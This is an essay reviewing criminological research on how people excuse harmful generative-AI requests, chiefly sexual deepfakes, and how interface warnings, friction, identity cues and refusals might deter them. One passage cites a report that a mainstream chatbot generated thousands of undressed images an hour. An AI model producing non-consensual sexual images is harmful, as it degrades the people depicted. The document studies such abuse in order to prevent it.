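# How users rationalize harmful AI requests, and whether interface design changes what they do

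## Harmful requests and the points where an interface can intervene

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or code from a written instruction, or prompt. Some people use them to hurt or cheat others, for example by asking for a fake nude of someone they know, a script for a scam, or an essay to hand in as their own work. Often they accept the rule they are breaking but have a reason why it doesn't apply this time, for instance that the picture isn't real or that it was only a joke. Such reasons let people break the rule without feeling guilty, and criminologists call them techniques of neutralization. Gresham Sykes and David Matza sorted the common ones into five types in 1957.

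Excuses matter to designers because people who need one may be easier to stop than people who don't. Designers have roughly four kinds of intervention to try. A warning, or deterrence message, appears at the moment of the attempt and states the risk, the illegality or the harm. Friction adds time, effort or cost to getting what the user wants. An identity cue signals that users are identifiable or reminds them what kind of person they believe they are. The in-model response is the AI system's own reply, such as a refusal, an explanation, a partial answer or a referral to help. Researchers have tested such measures mostly on search engines, on pornography sites and in laboratory cheating tasks, so most conclusions about AI users involve some extrapolation.

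### From the idea to the shared image

A student has a photo of a classmate, copied from her social media page, and is thinking of asking an image tool to undress her. The output would be a sexual deepfake, a sexual image or video of a real person that someone makes or alters with AI without that person's consent. If the classmate is under 18, it would also be child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), all but ten countries had outlawed CSAM as of 2023, though definitions vary.

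The student first has to find a tool. The child-safety organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). Thorn's summary, *1 in 8 teens know someone targeted by deepfake nudes*, reports that 2% admitted to having made deepfake nudes, and that most of those had learned of the tools through app stores, search engines or social media. So the companies with the earliest chance to intervene may not run an image model. A search engine can put a warning above the results, and an app store can remove the app.

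It is unclear how many young people get this far. In *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, Steel (2026) surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 and reported that 55.3% had created at least one image with a nudification tool. Steel asked about both consensual and non-consensual use, which may explain some of the gap between this figure and Thorn's 2%. It is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so neither figure is safe to rely on.

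An interface can next intervene when a user opens the tool. For *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) walked through 20 undressing websites in July 2024 and recorded each screen a user would see, but uploaded no photos. Fourteen sites asked users to confirm that they were adults. Ten mentioned in their terms of service that the person in the photo must consent, and only seven put that requirement anywhere a user would normally see it. Seven required the person in the photo to be an adult, but the researchers found that requirement only in the terms of service. Four let users start generating without logging in. The sites are also cheap to use. In an article for USENIX, the computing association that published the study, the researchers put the average price at $0.64, compared with $87.50 for a deepfake video commissioned from a specialist.

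Then the student uploads the photo and makes the request, either by choosing from a menu on a dedicated site or by typing a sentence to a general-purpose assistant. The typed request may include a pretext (a false reason meant to get the model to comply). The interface could show a warning, impose a delay or display the account name just before the student submits the request, and the model replies just after. If the model refuses, the student can rephrase, give up, or turn to another product or other people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the forum 4chan, describes anonymous users asking strangers to make the images for them, with no explicit limits on whom they may target.

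If the tool complies, the user still has to decide whether to keep the image, delete it or send it to the class group chat. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) follows these images from creation through circulation and treats the platforms that carry them as part of the same system. A messaging or social media company can still act at this point, but the image already exists.

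The operator of an undressing site controls the best places for a warning but makes money when requests go through. Most designers who have both the opportunity and a motive to intervene work on search engines, app stores, social platforms and general-purpose AI products.

### What makes a request harmful

A request is harmful when the output, or the person's intended use of it, would wrong someone else or break a rule that binds the person asking. Google researchers collected 191 reported cases of generative AI misuse from January 2023 to March 2024. About nine in ten exploited the tools' ordinary capabilities, and few involved attacks on the systems themselves (Iyer, 2024, *Researchers Develop Taxonomy of Generative AI Misuse From Real World Data*). The most common aim was to sway public opinion (27% of cases), and scams made up 18%. Since the cases came largely from media reports, the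 percentages reflect what journalists found newsworthy, and a deepfake that circulates only within a school would seldom be included. The finding that most misuse takes little technical skill probably holds despite this bias. Kelley and colleagues brought together 43 trust-and-safety experts, in fields from child safety to violent extremism, who likewise thought that generative AI makes it easier to produce harmful content.

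The definition depends on facts that an interface often cannot detect. A woman may upload her own photo to an undressing site, but the same request with a classmate's photo is abuse. A system can estimate who is in a picture or how old they look, but it cannot tell from the image whether they consented. The user does know, which is one reason to address the user as well as filter the request.

### Curious, opportunistic and committed users

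Three kinds of user might send that same request. The curious user wants to see whether the tool works. The opportunistic user would not go to much trouble, but the tool is available and nobody seems to object. The committed user has already decided to act and knows, or will learn, where to go.

Criminology has a similar distinction. In *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, Cornish and Clarke (2003) describe a "predatory" offender, who has few scruples and has already decided to offend, and a "mundane" one, a basically law-abiding person who feels guilt, has a stake in society and needs excuses. Mundane offenders are only provisionally ready to act, so an appeal to conscience can still stop them at the last moment. The same appeal can influence beginners. Predatory offenders may be unaffected by it and respond only to effort, risk and reward. A further type, the "provoked"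 offender, reacts to pressure or insult, as when someone makes a deepfake of a former partner after an argument.

Cornish and Clarke call these types crude, and applying them to AI users takes some care. Their mundane offences, such as speeding and fiddling expenses, are ones that many people half excuse. Some young people apparently see sexual deepfakes as similarly ambiguous. One in five teenagers told Thorn that it was legal to make a deepfake nude of somebody else, including a minor. Other users plainly know what they are doing. ISD found that people requesting such images often aimed to humiliate the target in public, and that control and power were a more basic motive than sexual gratification. That finding describes more committed users, since people who post requests in forums are likely to be more committed than those who try an app once.

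The seriousness of an offence does not show that everyone who commits it has a lasting motive to commit it. Wortley and Smallbone (2006), in *Applying situational principles to sexual offenses against children*, used the records of 323 convicted offenders, 169 of whom also gave detailed self-reports. Fewer than a quarter had earlier convictions for sexual offences, while around 60% had earlier convictions for other crimes. Wortley and Smallbone concluded that many were better described as opportunists than as people driven by a fixed deviant interest. Convictions miss undetected offences, so the true share of repeat offenders must be higher, and the study concerned physical abuse rather than images. Still, it is evidence against the assumption that changing the setting cannot affect sexual offending.

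A notice's average effect can mislead designers. A notice that turns away most curious users but no committed ones would look successful in a count of attempts, but might do little for the people whom committed users target.

### Situational crime prevention and its five levers

Situational crime prevention, which Ronald Clarke and others have developed since about 1980, aims to prevent crime by changing the setting. Practitioners study where, when and how a particular crime happens, then alter those conditions. Wortley and Smallbone summarize the approach as "creating safe environments rather than creating safe individuals". Much of it rests on a rational-choice view in which people weigh, often badly, the expected drawbacks and benefits of an act.

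Early versions had three levers: raising the effort, raising the risk and reducing the reward. Clarke added removing excuses in the 1990s, drawing on neutralization research. Cornish and Clarke added reducing provocations in 2003, in response to the psychologist Richard Wortley. The resulting chart, *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, lists five techniques under each lever. Steering locks raise the effort of stealing a car. Driver IDs in taxis raise the risk of misbehaving by reducing anonymity. Ink tags reduce the reward of stealing clothes by spoiling them. Fixed fares remove a cause of quarrels with cab drivers, and a "Shoplifting is stealing" sign removes an excuse.

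The chart predates generative AI, so placing AI interface measures on it is a matter of interpretation. The following fit seems reasonable.

| Measure | In the classmate case | Lever | Nearest technique on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | A login, a fee or a wait before the image appears | Raise effort | Control access to facilities |
| Identity cue | The user's verified name beside the upload button | Raise risk; remove excuses | Reduce anonymity; alert conscience |
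| Warning | A notice at upload that the act is illegal and hurts the person shown | Remove excuses; raise risk if it mentions detection | Post instructions; alert conscience |
| In-model response: refusal | No image | Reduce reward; raise effort if the user must look elsewhere | Deny benefits |
| In-model response: explanation or referral | A reason why the request is wrong, or a link to help | Remove excuses | Set rules; assist compliance |

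None of the four measures is mainly intended to reduce provocation, but any of them can accidentally provoke users. Cornish and Clarke warn that petty or plainly unenforceable rules may challenge even a mundane offender, and that a sign against shoplifting may bring shoplifting to mind. A refusal that lectures a merely curious user could provoke them in the same way.

They also point out that one cue can carry several messages. If a warning reduces attempts, it may have appealed to users' consciences or made them think somebody was watching, and a simple before-and-after count cannot distinguish between the two. The difference matters for committed users, because only the thought of being watched is likely to influence them.

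Wortley argued that a setting can give a motive to someone who had none. Cornish and Clarke replied that people mostly bring their motives with them, and that permissive surroundings more often let people act on a wish they already have than create a new one. If Wortley is right, an advertisement for an undressing app could give a student the idea of using one. Cornish and Clarke's view implies that a half-willing student mainly learns from the advertisement that making such images is easy and that other people do it. Both views support taking the advertisement down, though Cornish and Clarke would expect this to have less effect.

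### What users see at present

According to the rational-choice account, a setting with few "moral markers" helps a mundane offender stay ready to act. Generative AI interfaces seem to have had few of these markers. Luera, Rossi and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than a hundred research articles for *Survey of User Interface Design and Interaction Techniques in Generative AI Applications* and reported that the systems they covered gave "little to no warning" that a query could lead to misuse. They recommended that a system tell the user when a request counts as misuse and explain why. Their example was a user who asks for a chatbot that answers social media posts with misinformation.

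That finding is weaker than it sounds. Luera and colleagues did not report how many systems had warnings and how many did not. Many of the systems were research prototypes for drawing, coding or data analysis, where misuse hardly comes up. The survey also covered deliberate user actions, such as prompting and selecting, so it was not designed to catalogue refusals in a model's replies.

These products can change a lot in two years, and nobody seems to have published a comparable count for the leading ones as they stand in late 2026. A team led by Lan Gao at the University of Chicago has examined moderation in consumer products through company policies and users' experiences, but this work does not show how often a warning appears before a harmful request. The limited evidence on AI "undressing" suggests that it remained easy to do. Bernard (2025), in *New Study Examines Features and Policies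 for 29 AI 'Undressing' Apps*, reported that unskilled users could still make such images quickly and cheaply, often from one photo of a face. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a map of the technologies behind these images, cites a January 2026 Bloomberg report that Grok, the mainstream chatbot built into the social network X, had generated thousands of undressed images an hour.

### Judging whether a measure works

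Studies of warnings, friction and the rest use very different yardsticks. From weakest to strongest they are:

1. Stated intention: people say that they would stop, or would not start.
2. A click on a help link: the user follows a link to counselling or information.
3. An abandoned attempt: the user leaves without completing the act.
4. Fewer repeat attempts: the same person tries less often over the following days or months.
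5. Less harm to victims: fewer people become targets, or what happens to them is less severe.

Success at one level may not carry over to the next. For one thing, people don't always do what they say they would. In Thorn's survey, 62% of young people who had not been victims said they would tell a parent if someone made a deepfake nude of them, but only 34% of victims had done so. These were different people, and telling a parent is a different kind of decision from making a harmful request, but the gap suggests how much hypothetical answers can differ from behavior.

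Clicking a help link is at least behaviour, but the student might click out of curiosity, read for ten seconds and go back to the upload page. Abandonment is closer to the outcome that matters, but someone who leaves one site may finish on another (displacement) or return that evening. Tracking repeat attempts partly solves this problem if researchers can recognise the same person after a change of account or tool, which they often can't.

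Harm to victims is the most important measure and the hardest to collect, because many people never learn that an image of them exists. Harm also varies widely between users. One user who posts a picture to the whole school may do more damage than fifty who make one and delete it, so the number of attempts can fall sharply while harm barely changes. Conversely, an intervention that stopped only the sharing would leave the number of attempts unchanged but still greatly reduce the harm to the person pictured.

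Results at any of these levels usually come as percentage points or odds ratios, which are easy to confuse. Suppose 20 of 100 users abandon the attempt when they see no warning, and 30 of another 100 abandon it when they see one. The share who abandon it is 10 percentage points higher with the warning. The odds of abandoning it are the number who stop divided by the number who continue, which is 20/80, or 0.25, without the warning and 30/70, or about 0.43, with it. The odds ratio is 0.43 divided by 0.25, or about 1.7. A ratio of 1 would mean the warning made no difference.

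An increase from 20% to 30% means 50% more people stopped, not the 70% that an odds ratio of 1.7 might suggest. The practical size of an odds ratio also depends on the starting rate. If only 2% of users abandoned the attempt without a warning, the same ratio would raise the figure to about 3.4%, a gain of 1.4 percentage points instead of 10.

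## Techniques of neutralization and whether they cause wrongdoing

Designers who write a notice such as "this hurts a real person" assume that users care about hurting people but have found a way to avoid thinking about it. Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, developed the theory behind that assumption to explain juvenile delinquency. They doubted the view, held by Albert Cohen and some other sociologists of the time, that delinquents belonged to a subculture with inverted values, in which stealing was right. Many delinquents seemed guilty or ashamed when caught. Delinquents also admired honest people, and their families usually agreed that crime was wrong. They had rules about whom they could victimize, such as not stealing from friends, which would be odd if they saw nothing wrong with stealing. Sykes and Matza admitted that much of the evidence about guilt came from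 the impressions of people who worked with young offenders, and advised caution in using it.

That left the question of why people break rules they believe in. Sykes and Matza started from the fact that most rules have exceptions. Most people think killing is wrong but make an exception for enemy soldiers in battle, and criminal law has defences such as compulsion and self-defence. Delinquents stretch these exceptions further than a court or their neighbours would, which lets them break the rule without much damage to their self-image. Sykes and Matza proposed that these rationalizations come before the act and make it possible, as well as after it. Most people had thought that offenders made them up afterwards.

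### The five techniques and later additions

They sorted the excuses into five types. The AI examples here are hypothetical.

1. Denial of responsibility: the person blames an accident or outside forces, such as bad company or unloving parents. A user of an undressing app might think that the software made the picture and they only pressed a button.
2. Denial of injury: the person thinks that nobody really got hurt. Sykes and Matza's delinquents called vandalism "mischief" and car theft "borrowing". A student might think that a fake nude can't harm a classmate because it doesn't show her actual body.
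3. Denial of the victim: the person admits the harm but thinks the target deserved it. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of a former girlfriend might see it as payback for leaving him.
4. Condemnation of the condemners: the person changes the subject to the faults of whoever objects. After a chatbot refuses to write an essay, a student might decide that a company that trained its model on other people's writing has no business objecting to plagiarism.
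5. Appeal to higher loyalties: the person puts friends or a group ahead of the wider rule. Someone might generate fake reviews to keep a friend's café open.

Sykes and Matza also described a less obvious way of denying the victim. A victim who is absent, unknown or abstract is easy to forget, so the offender's conscience may never come into play. This probably matters more than revenge in many AI cases. Someone who asks for a batch of scam emails will never meet the recipients. If the user hasn't thought about them at all, there may be no excuse for a warning to address, and the warning would first have to remind the user that the emails would harm someone.

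Later researchers added more types. Minor (1981), in another paper called *Techniques of Neutralization*, added the defence of necessity, in which people say they had no acceptable alternative. A student with a deadline in the morning might use it to justify having a chatbot write the whole essay. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, credit Cromwell and Thurman with adding postponement in 2003. A student using postponement would put off thinking about whether the request is acceptable until the essay is in. In the metaphor of the ledger, added in 1974, people reason that their good deeds have earned them an occasional bad one.

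The growing list of techniques had many overlaps, so Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018), in *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, collected 1,251 different examples from the academic and professional literature and sorted them into four groups. The first is distorting the facts, for instance by saying that an image harmed nobody. The second is negating the norm, which means accepting the facts but denying that the rule settles the matter, perhaps because everyone else does the same. The third is admitting that the act was wrong but blaming the circumstances, such as a deadline or pressure from friends. The fourth, hiding behind oneself, is pleading ignorance or weak self-control. Each group contains three techniques with five variants apiece, making 60 variants in all. When nine academics and practitioners sorted 30 of the examples, they chose the same variant as Kaptein and van Helvoort 85%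 of the time. The agreement is good, but 30 examples can cover at most half of the variants.

Kaptein and van Helvoort rank the groups by how much room each leaves for further excuses. A student who loses the argument that a fake nude is harmless can still say that everyone makes them, then that friends pushed for it, and finally that it was a moment of weakness. Going the other way is harder, because someone who pleads weakness has already admitted that the act was wrong. Kaptein and van Helvoort based this order on logic rather than on observing people in arguments, and they don't expect everyone to follow it. Still, it suggests that a designer who answers one excuse may leave the user with several others.

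### Moral disengagement, dissonance and distorted beliefs

In psychologist Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement, people normally behave well because they would otherwise condemn themselves, but they can switch off this self-condemnation in several ways. They may recast the act as serving a good cause, describe it in milder terms, or compare it with something worse. They may shift responsibility to someone else, spread it across a group, or ignore the consequences. They may also blame the victim or see the victim as less than human. Ljubičić, Ignjatović and Ilić (2018) call these ideas virtually identical to Sykes and Matza's and complain that Bandura never acknowledged the resemblance.

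Sykes and Matza's neutralization theory and Bandura's theory of moral disengagement mostly describe the same rationalizations. Bandura's ignoring the consequences corresponds to denial of injury, and his blaming the victim corresponds to denial of the victim. Condemnation of the condemners matches Bandura's categories less closely. The theories differ more in their starting points. Sykes and Matza wanted to explain why offenders break rules they believe in, while Bandura started from how self-control works in anyone. Research on the two theories often uses similar questionnaires, and Ljubičić and colleagues used a scale that Ribeaud and Eisner had based on both. Evidence about one theory is therefore usually relevant to the other.

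Cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger described in 1957, is the discomfort of holding two conflicting beliefs. People can relieve it by changing one of them. *‘I Had No Choice’* (Bradbury, Bleakley and Martellozzo, 2024) suggests that neutralization is one way of doing so, and describes people working backwards to justify what they have done. This explanation fits excuses that follow an act. A student who thinks of himself as decent, and has just made a fake nude of a classmate, can reduce the discomfort by deciding that it was only a joke. If he had decided this beforehand, it would have been a neutralization in Sykes and Matza's original sense. The excuse can be worded the same way in both cases, so its wording doesn't show whether he thought of it before or after the act.

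Clinicians who work with people convicted of sexual offences also use the term "cognitive distortions" for beliefs that support or excuse the abuse. These include both excuses for a particular act and settled views about victims. Ljubičić and colleagues describe a study of 114 rapists, many of whom maintained that women usually say no when they mean yes. A man who sincerely believes this may not think he committed rape, and so have no guilt to neutralize. Another man may know that women who say no mean it, but tell himself that this case was different. The two men can sound alike in an interview. A short message might weaken the second man's excuse, but the first man's belief is more likely to need longer treatment.

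### The argument that design depends on

Suppose a company wants to reduce sexual deepfakes by showing a notice that answers the excuse "it isn't real". The plan depends on four premises:

1. The user accepts the rule against hurting or degrading someone in this way.
2. The excuse comes before the act.
3. The excuse helps cause the act, so that at least some users wouldn't go ahead without it.
4. Blocking the excuse reduces the act.

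A notice on the upload page that rebuts an excuse such as "it isn't real" may not stop a student from making a degrading image of a classmate. A student who sees nothing wrong with making the image doesn't need an excuse. If the student thinks of the excuse only after making the image, there is nothing for the notice to rebut when it appears. A student who thinks of it beforehand may want the image badly enough to make it even without the excuse. And a student who does depend on the excuse may find another once the notice rebuts it.

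All four premises can be true of some users and false of others. In an invented example, 80 of 100 users accept the rule, 40 of those 80 have an excuse in mind before they make the request, and 10 of those 40 would stop without it. A notice that removed every excuse would then prevent 10 requests in 100, and a realistic notice would prevent fewer. The notice could still be worth having because it takes little effort to show. But a designer who assumed that everyone with an excuse depended on it would expect four times the effect.

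### Whether people accept the rules they break

Robert Agnew's 1994 study of violence supports the first premise without relying on what offenders tell the authorities. Agnew analysed two waves of the National Youth Survey, which followed a national sample of American adolescents, with about 1,600 respondents in each wave. Few approved of violence in general or were indifferent to it, but a large percentage accepted justifications for it in particular situations. Most of the questions concerned denial of the victim, such as whether it is all right to hit someone who has provoked you. These results match Sykes and Matza's theory, which implies that people support a rule while accepting generous exceptions to it.

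Travis Hirschi was more sceptical. His 1969 book *Causes of Delinquency*, based on data from Contra Costa County, California, described the delinquent as relatively free of the attachments, ambitions and moral beliefs that keep most people within the law. On this view, some young people don't need much of an excuse to break a rule because they feel only weakly bound by it. People feel bound to different degrees, and Agnew's results don't rule this view out, since an adolescent can say in a survey that violence is wrong without caring very much.

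The premise looks weakest for people committed to crime. In 2005 Volkan Topalli reported on interviews with active drug dealers, street robbers and carjackers in St. Louis. These offenders wanted to live up to the "code of the streets", and conventionally good behaviour could damage their image, so when they used neutralizations, it was to excuse that behaviour. *Neutralization Without Drift*, a later study in the *British Journal of Criminology*, questions this conclusion. The carjackers in its sample did excuse their bad conduct, although they remained committed to crime. Both findings could be correct, since a carjacker may want to impress other criminals and also dislike thinking of himself as cruel.

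St. Louis carjackers are very different from teenagers with an undressing app, but they are a better guide to forums whose members make sexual deepfakes on request. If a forum's members admire skill and mock restraint, someone who turns down a request may have to justify refusing. A notice that appeals to ordinary decency would mean little to these members, and they might even laugh at it.

Experience may also reduce the need for excuses. McCarthy and Stewart surveyed 95 adult offenders and reported in 1998 that people more deeply involved in crime had less need to justify it, a pattern they called gradual desensitization. The sample is small, and the pattern could also arise if people who never felt much guilt go on to commit the most crime. If McCarthy and Stewart are right, a user who needs an excuse to request a first fake image might not need one after requesting dozens.

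AI products add a difficulty because users may accept one rule and not another. The one in five teenagers who told Thorn that making a deepfake nude of someone else was legal could hardly have been excusing a breach of the law, though they may still have thought it was a nasty thing to do. Similarly, someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't refuse to write violent fiction disagrees with the company and may have no guilt to suppress. The first premise is therefore safer for rules against hurting an identifiable person than for the finer points of a usage policy. It probably holds for most curious and opportunistic users whose requests would hurt such a person, because few people openly defend humiliating a classmate.

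### Whether the excuse comes first

Hirschi also asked whether delinquents form their excuses before or after they offend. Hamlin argued in 1988 that people mostly produce them afterwards, when someone questions their behaviour. On that account, excuses help people manage guilt and blame but don't free them from moral restraint beforehand. Kaptein and van Helvoort report that Shadd Maruna and Heith Copes, who reviewed five decades of research in 2005, considered the confusion between excuses made before and after the act to be the theory's most significant stumbling point. Kaptein and van Helvoort themselves treat the two as interchangeable, which makes sense for a catalogue of excuses but means their 1,251 examples can't help settle when people form them.

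Much of the vivid evidence about excuses has the same limitation, because it comes from accounts given after the event. Bradbury and colleagues analysed 100 anonymous posts on Reddit and the legal advice site Avvo, in which adults described sexual encounters with minors on live chat sites such as Omegle. The researchers recorded 89 instances of posters blaming the child, including 24 in which the poster claimed the child had lied about their age. Anonymity may have made the posters franker than they would have been with the police. But they were writing after the chats, and most had an obvious reason to make themselves look less guilty, so the posts can't show whether any of them had the same thoughts at the time.

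Surveys that question the same people more than once give better evidence of whether justifications cause wrongdoing. Agnew compared the justifications that adolescents accepted in one wave of the National Youth Survey with their violence in the next, a year later. He concluded that accepting the justifications contributed to later violence. Minor surveyed 478 students twice about excuses and petty misbehaviour, including fighting, marijuana use and being drunk and disorderly. Students' acceptance of excuses in the first survey was related to their later misbehaviour. The relationship was stronger among students who had already misbehaved in the same way, although Minor had expected the theory to apply mainly to people without a history of deviance.

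This result makes the dispute over timing seem less stark, because an excuse that someone invents after a first offence is available before the second. A student might make one fake image on impulse, feel bad, decide that it was harmless and make another the next week. Hirschi would then be right to doubt that the excuse came before the first image, but it would come before the second, as Sykes and Matza argued.

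These surveys, however, measured whether people accepted an excuse in general. Someone may agree in March that it is fine to hit a person who insults them, then hit someone in November without thinking of that principle. AI companies could in theory record excuses closer to the act, because users sometimes type a justification before the system has produced anything, but the user may not believe it. The evidence supports the second premise for many repeat offenders and is weaker for first-time offenders, so a first-time user may reach the upload page without a settled excuse.

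### Whether the excuse makes a difference

The strongest correlations in this literature come from a study of workplace computer security. In *Neutralization*, Siponen and Vance (2010) asked employees to read a short story about someone who broke a company rule and say how likely they were to do the same. One character copied a customer database to an unencrypted USB drive to work on while travelling. Another left her workstation logged in so that colleagues could use it, and a third shared his password with a co-worker. Employees also said how far they agreed with various excuses and what they thought would happen to them if they broke the rules.

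| What the survey measured | Correlation with stated intention to break the rule |
|---|---|
| Appeal to higher loyalties | 0.66 |
| Defence of necessity | 0.57 |
| Metaphor of the ledger | 0.55 |
| Denial of injury | 0.53 |
| Condemnation of the condemners | 0.45 |
| Denial of responsibility | 0.34 |
| Shame | −0.26 |
| Formal sanctions | −0.28 |
| Informal sanctions, such as losing colleagues' respect | −0.30 |

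A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means that they move together perfectly. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common. That share is about 44% for appeal to higher loyalties and 9% or less for each of the measures of shame and punishment. Taken at face value, these figures imply that companies would do better to work on employees' excuses than to threaten them.

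The figures should be read with caution. They measure stated intention, which is the weakest measure for judging an intervention. People also gave their intentions and their opinions of the excuses in the same questionnaire, and someone who already meant to share a password had a reason to agree that sharing is sometimes all right. Siponen and Vance ran statistical checks and found no sign that using one questionnaire had seriously distorted the results, but such checks can't show whether the intention or the excuse came first. The stories also supplied an excuse, because all three characters expected to save the company time. The questions on higher loyalties asked whether it was all right to break the rules to get work done, which may be why this excuse had the highest correlation. A person making a fake nude can't appeal to an employer's deadline, so the ranking of the excuses is unlikely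 to carry over to sexual deepfakes. It may be more useful for understanding employees who paste confidential files into a chatbot.

Studies of actual delinquency have had less dramatic results. Ljubičić and colleagues summarize the quantitative research as showing a positive but generally weak correlation between accepting excuses and offending. Excuses could still matter a lot to a few people, and Agnew's study gives some reason to think they do. In that study, the link between excuses and later violence was strongest among adolescents who disapproved of violence and had delinquent friends. Sykes and Matza's theory can explain why disapproval would matter, because it holds that only people who accept a rule need an excuse to break it. If excuses were merely a sign of a generally lawless character, this pattern would have no obvious explanation.

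Two longitudinal studies from 2014 reached conflicting conclusions about whether accepting excuses leads to delinquency or follows from it. *Causal Model of Neutralization Acceptance and Delinquency* (Topalli, Higgins and Copes) used data from young people in an American gang-prevention study. It found four groups that stayed distinct from age 12 to 16, and the groups that accepted more excuses also committed more delinquency. Its statistical model indicated a one-way effect of excuses on delinquency. *Rationalizing Delinquency* (Rebellon, Manasse and colleagues) followed 626 young people in New Hampshire and compared both directions of influence. It found some support for each, but behaviour affected attitudes much more than the reverse.

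The New Hampshire study is better evidence on which of the two effects is stronger, because Rebellon and colleagues set out to compare them. However, it measured attitudes towards delinquency, which include more than excuses. A teenager could come to approve of shoplifting after doing it and never need an excuse. Neither study randomly assigned young people to have an excuse, so both rely on statistical models to separate the effect of excuses from everything else about the people who hold them.

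Topalli and colleagues suggest that readiness to make excuses may be a lasting trait that differs between people, whereas Sykes and Matza described something people do in a situation. This is a further problem for designers, because a ten-second notice can't do much to change a trait that stays stable for four years. The notice might still interfere with a particular excuse, much as a short-tempered person can hold back on a particular occasion.

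Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher controls whether an excuse is available. Kaptein and van Helvoort describe 2005 laboratory work in which von Hippel, Lakin and Shakarchi found that people were more likely to cheat when they could pass it off as unintentional than when it was clearly deliberate. This is better evidence of causation than any of the surveys, though it concerns minor cheating. The participants may, however, have been avoiding other people's blame rather than their own guilt, since someone who can plead an accident has less to fear from being caught. Later experiments on cheating through AI have the same ambiguity.

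Maruna and Copes argued that neutralization theory had received mixed support partly because researchers used it to explain why people start offending, and that it is more useful for explaining why some people continue and others stop. This view fits most of these results, including those for Minor's students and the New Hampshire teenagers, which are consistent with behaviour encouraging excuses and excuses making the behaviour somewhat easier to repeat. Ozer and Nti still described the causal role of neutralizations as debated in 2026. Excuses seem to have a modest effect, which is probably greatest for people who dislike what they are doing and have done it before.

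Maruna and Copes also rejected the idea that all excuses are bad and that offenders reform only by accepting complete responsibility. Someone who says "I was drunk, and that isn't who I am" is making an excuse, but may also be keeping a self-image that makes them less likely to do it again. A designer who tried to remove every excuse could take away something that helps a user stop.

None of this establishes that blocking an excuse reduces the behavior it excuses. In Siponen and Vance's survey, the correlations between one excuse and another ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, so employees who accepted one tended to accept the others. A user who has several excuses can lose one and still go ahead. Testing the fourth premise requires challenging people's excuses and then recording what they do, as Siponen, Puhakainen and Vance (2019) set out to do in *Can Individuals’ Neutralization Techniques Be Overcome?*,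 a field experiment on password rules.

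## Excuses for sexual deepfakes and synthetic abuse images

Researchers have probably studied people's excuses for sexual deepfakes more directly than their excuses for any other harmful use of AI, although the studies are recent and small. Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) give the fullest accounts in *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*. In June 2024 they interviewed 10 people in Australia who had made and shared such images, and 15 who had been victims of them or of threats to make or share them.

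Eight of the ten perpetrators were men, and their ages ranged from 22 to 53. Seven had also abused real intimate images, such as by sharing them without consent. None reported any legal penalty.

### What the perpetrators told interviewers

Many of the ten denied injuring anyone. A man whom Flynn and colleagues call Luca made images of male friends in sexual acts with other men, had some printed on T-shirts, and said it was funny. Idris thought such images were harmful when someone made them look real and spread them to ruin a reputation, but not when they were clearly a joke. Malik accepted that an image like his could compromise some people but felt his own was fine. All three accepted a rule and exempted themselves from it, much as Sykes and Matza's theory predicts. The joke excuse is also weaker than it sounds, because the humor in these cases came from embarrassing the person shown.

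Deon's excuse was a denial of the victim. He belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and shared pictures of a member's former girlfriend, taken from her account on OnlyFans, a subscription site where many people sell sexual images. A couple of members objected, but the rest decided that she was "fair game" because she had posted the pictures herself. That reasoning mistakes her consent to sell the pictures for consent to anything strangers might make from them. Deon also said that the group hadn't really seen her side and hadn't cared, which is closer to the absent victim that Sykes and Matza described.

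Several perpetrators said the software was easy to use, and Flynn and colleagues interpret this as a denial of responsibility that shifts blame to the technology. The interpretation is plausible but goes a little beyond the quotations, because calling something easy doesn't imply that one couldn't help doing it. Malik found the ease "quite scary". Jesse came closer to the classic denial of responsibility when he described feeling out of control with anger after a break-up. Blaming the tool may seem more convincing when a mainstream product makes the images on request, as Grok did in January 2026.

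The evidence for appeals to higher loyalties is mixed. Louis said that his friends were in awe of his images and that nobody told him not to send them. Luca felt pressure to perform for his group. Both men cared about their friends' approval, which is different from breaking a rule for a friend's sake. Jesse called his images of a former partner "art", which Flynn and colleagues also count as an appeal to higher loyalties. Bandura's idea of describing an act in milder terms seems to fit better, since Jesse had sent the images to WhatsApp groups at their workplace and to one that included the woman's adult daughter.

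Flynn and colleagues found little condemnation of the condemners, apart from a few suggestions that calling the behaviour abuse was oversensitive. Perhaps the perpetrators had few condemners to answer, since their friends mostly approved and the police hadn't been involved. Three of the victims had tried to report what happened, but the police took no action and told one just to delete the photo. Some victims played down the harm too. Emilia called the image of her a stupid joke that went too far, and Talia compared her experience with being hit and wondered whether it counted. A perpetrator who hears this from the person in the picture has less reason to doubt his excuse.

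The study can show which excuses exist but not how common they are. A recruitment company invited people on its database, 33 said they qualified, and 25 agreed to take part for a small payment. Those who felt most ashamed, or most at risk of prosecution, may well have stayed away, particularly as the Australian government was debating a new federal law on such images at the time. The perpetrators were all adults, with an average age of about 37, so their answers reveal little about what a 15-year-old would say. Flynn and colleagues also relied partly on existing theory when looking for excuses, so it is less surprising that they found the familiar ones. Like the forum posts that Bradbury and colleagues analysed, these accounts came after the act.

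### Curiosity as a motive and an excuse

Several perpetrators mentioned curiosity, which isn't one of the five classic techniques. Nova wanted to see what was possible and described a godlike buzz at having made something. Osmar, like others over 35, found the tools tempting because nothing like them had existed when he was young. These perpetrators were curious about the process of making the image, whereas earlier research on sexting had found sexual curiosity. Flynn and colleagues treat this curiosity about the process as both a motive and a way of neutralizing guilt.

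Curiosity about the technology can explain why somebody opens the tool. It becomes an excuse when the person describes making a nude of a colleague as testing software. A person who only wonders whether the software works could try it on a photo of themselves. Curiosity doesn't explain the choice of target, or why all ten perpetrators went on to share what they had made. Flynn and colleagues say that it was seldom the only motive.

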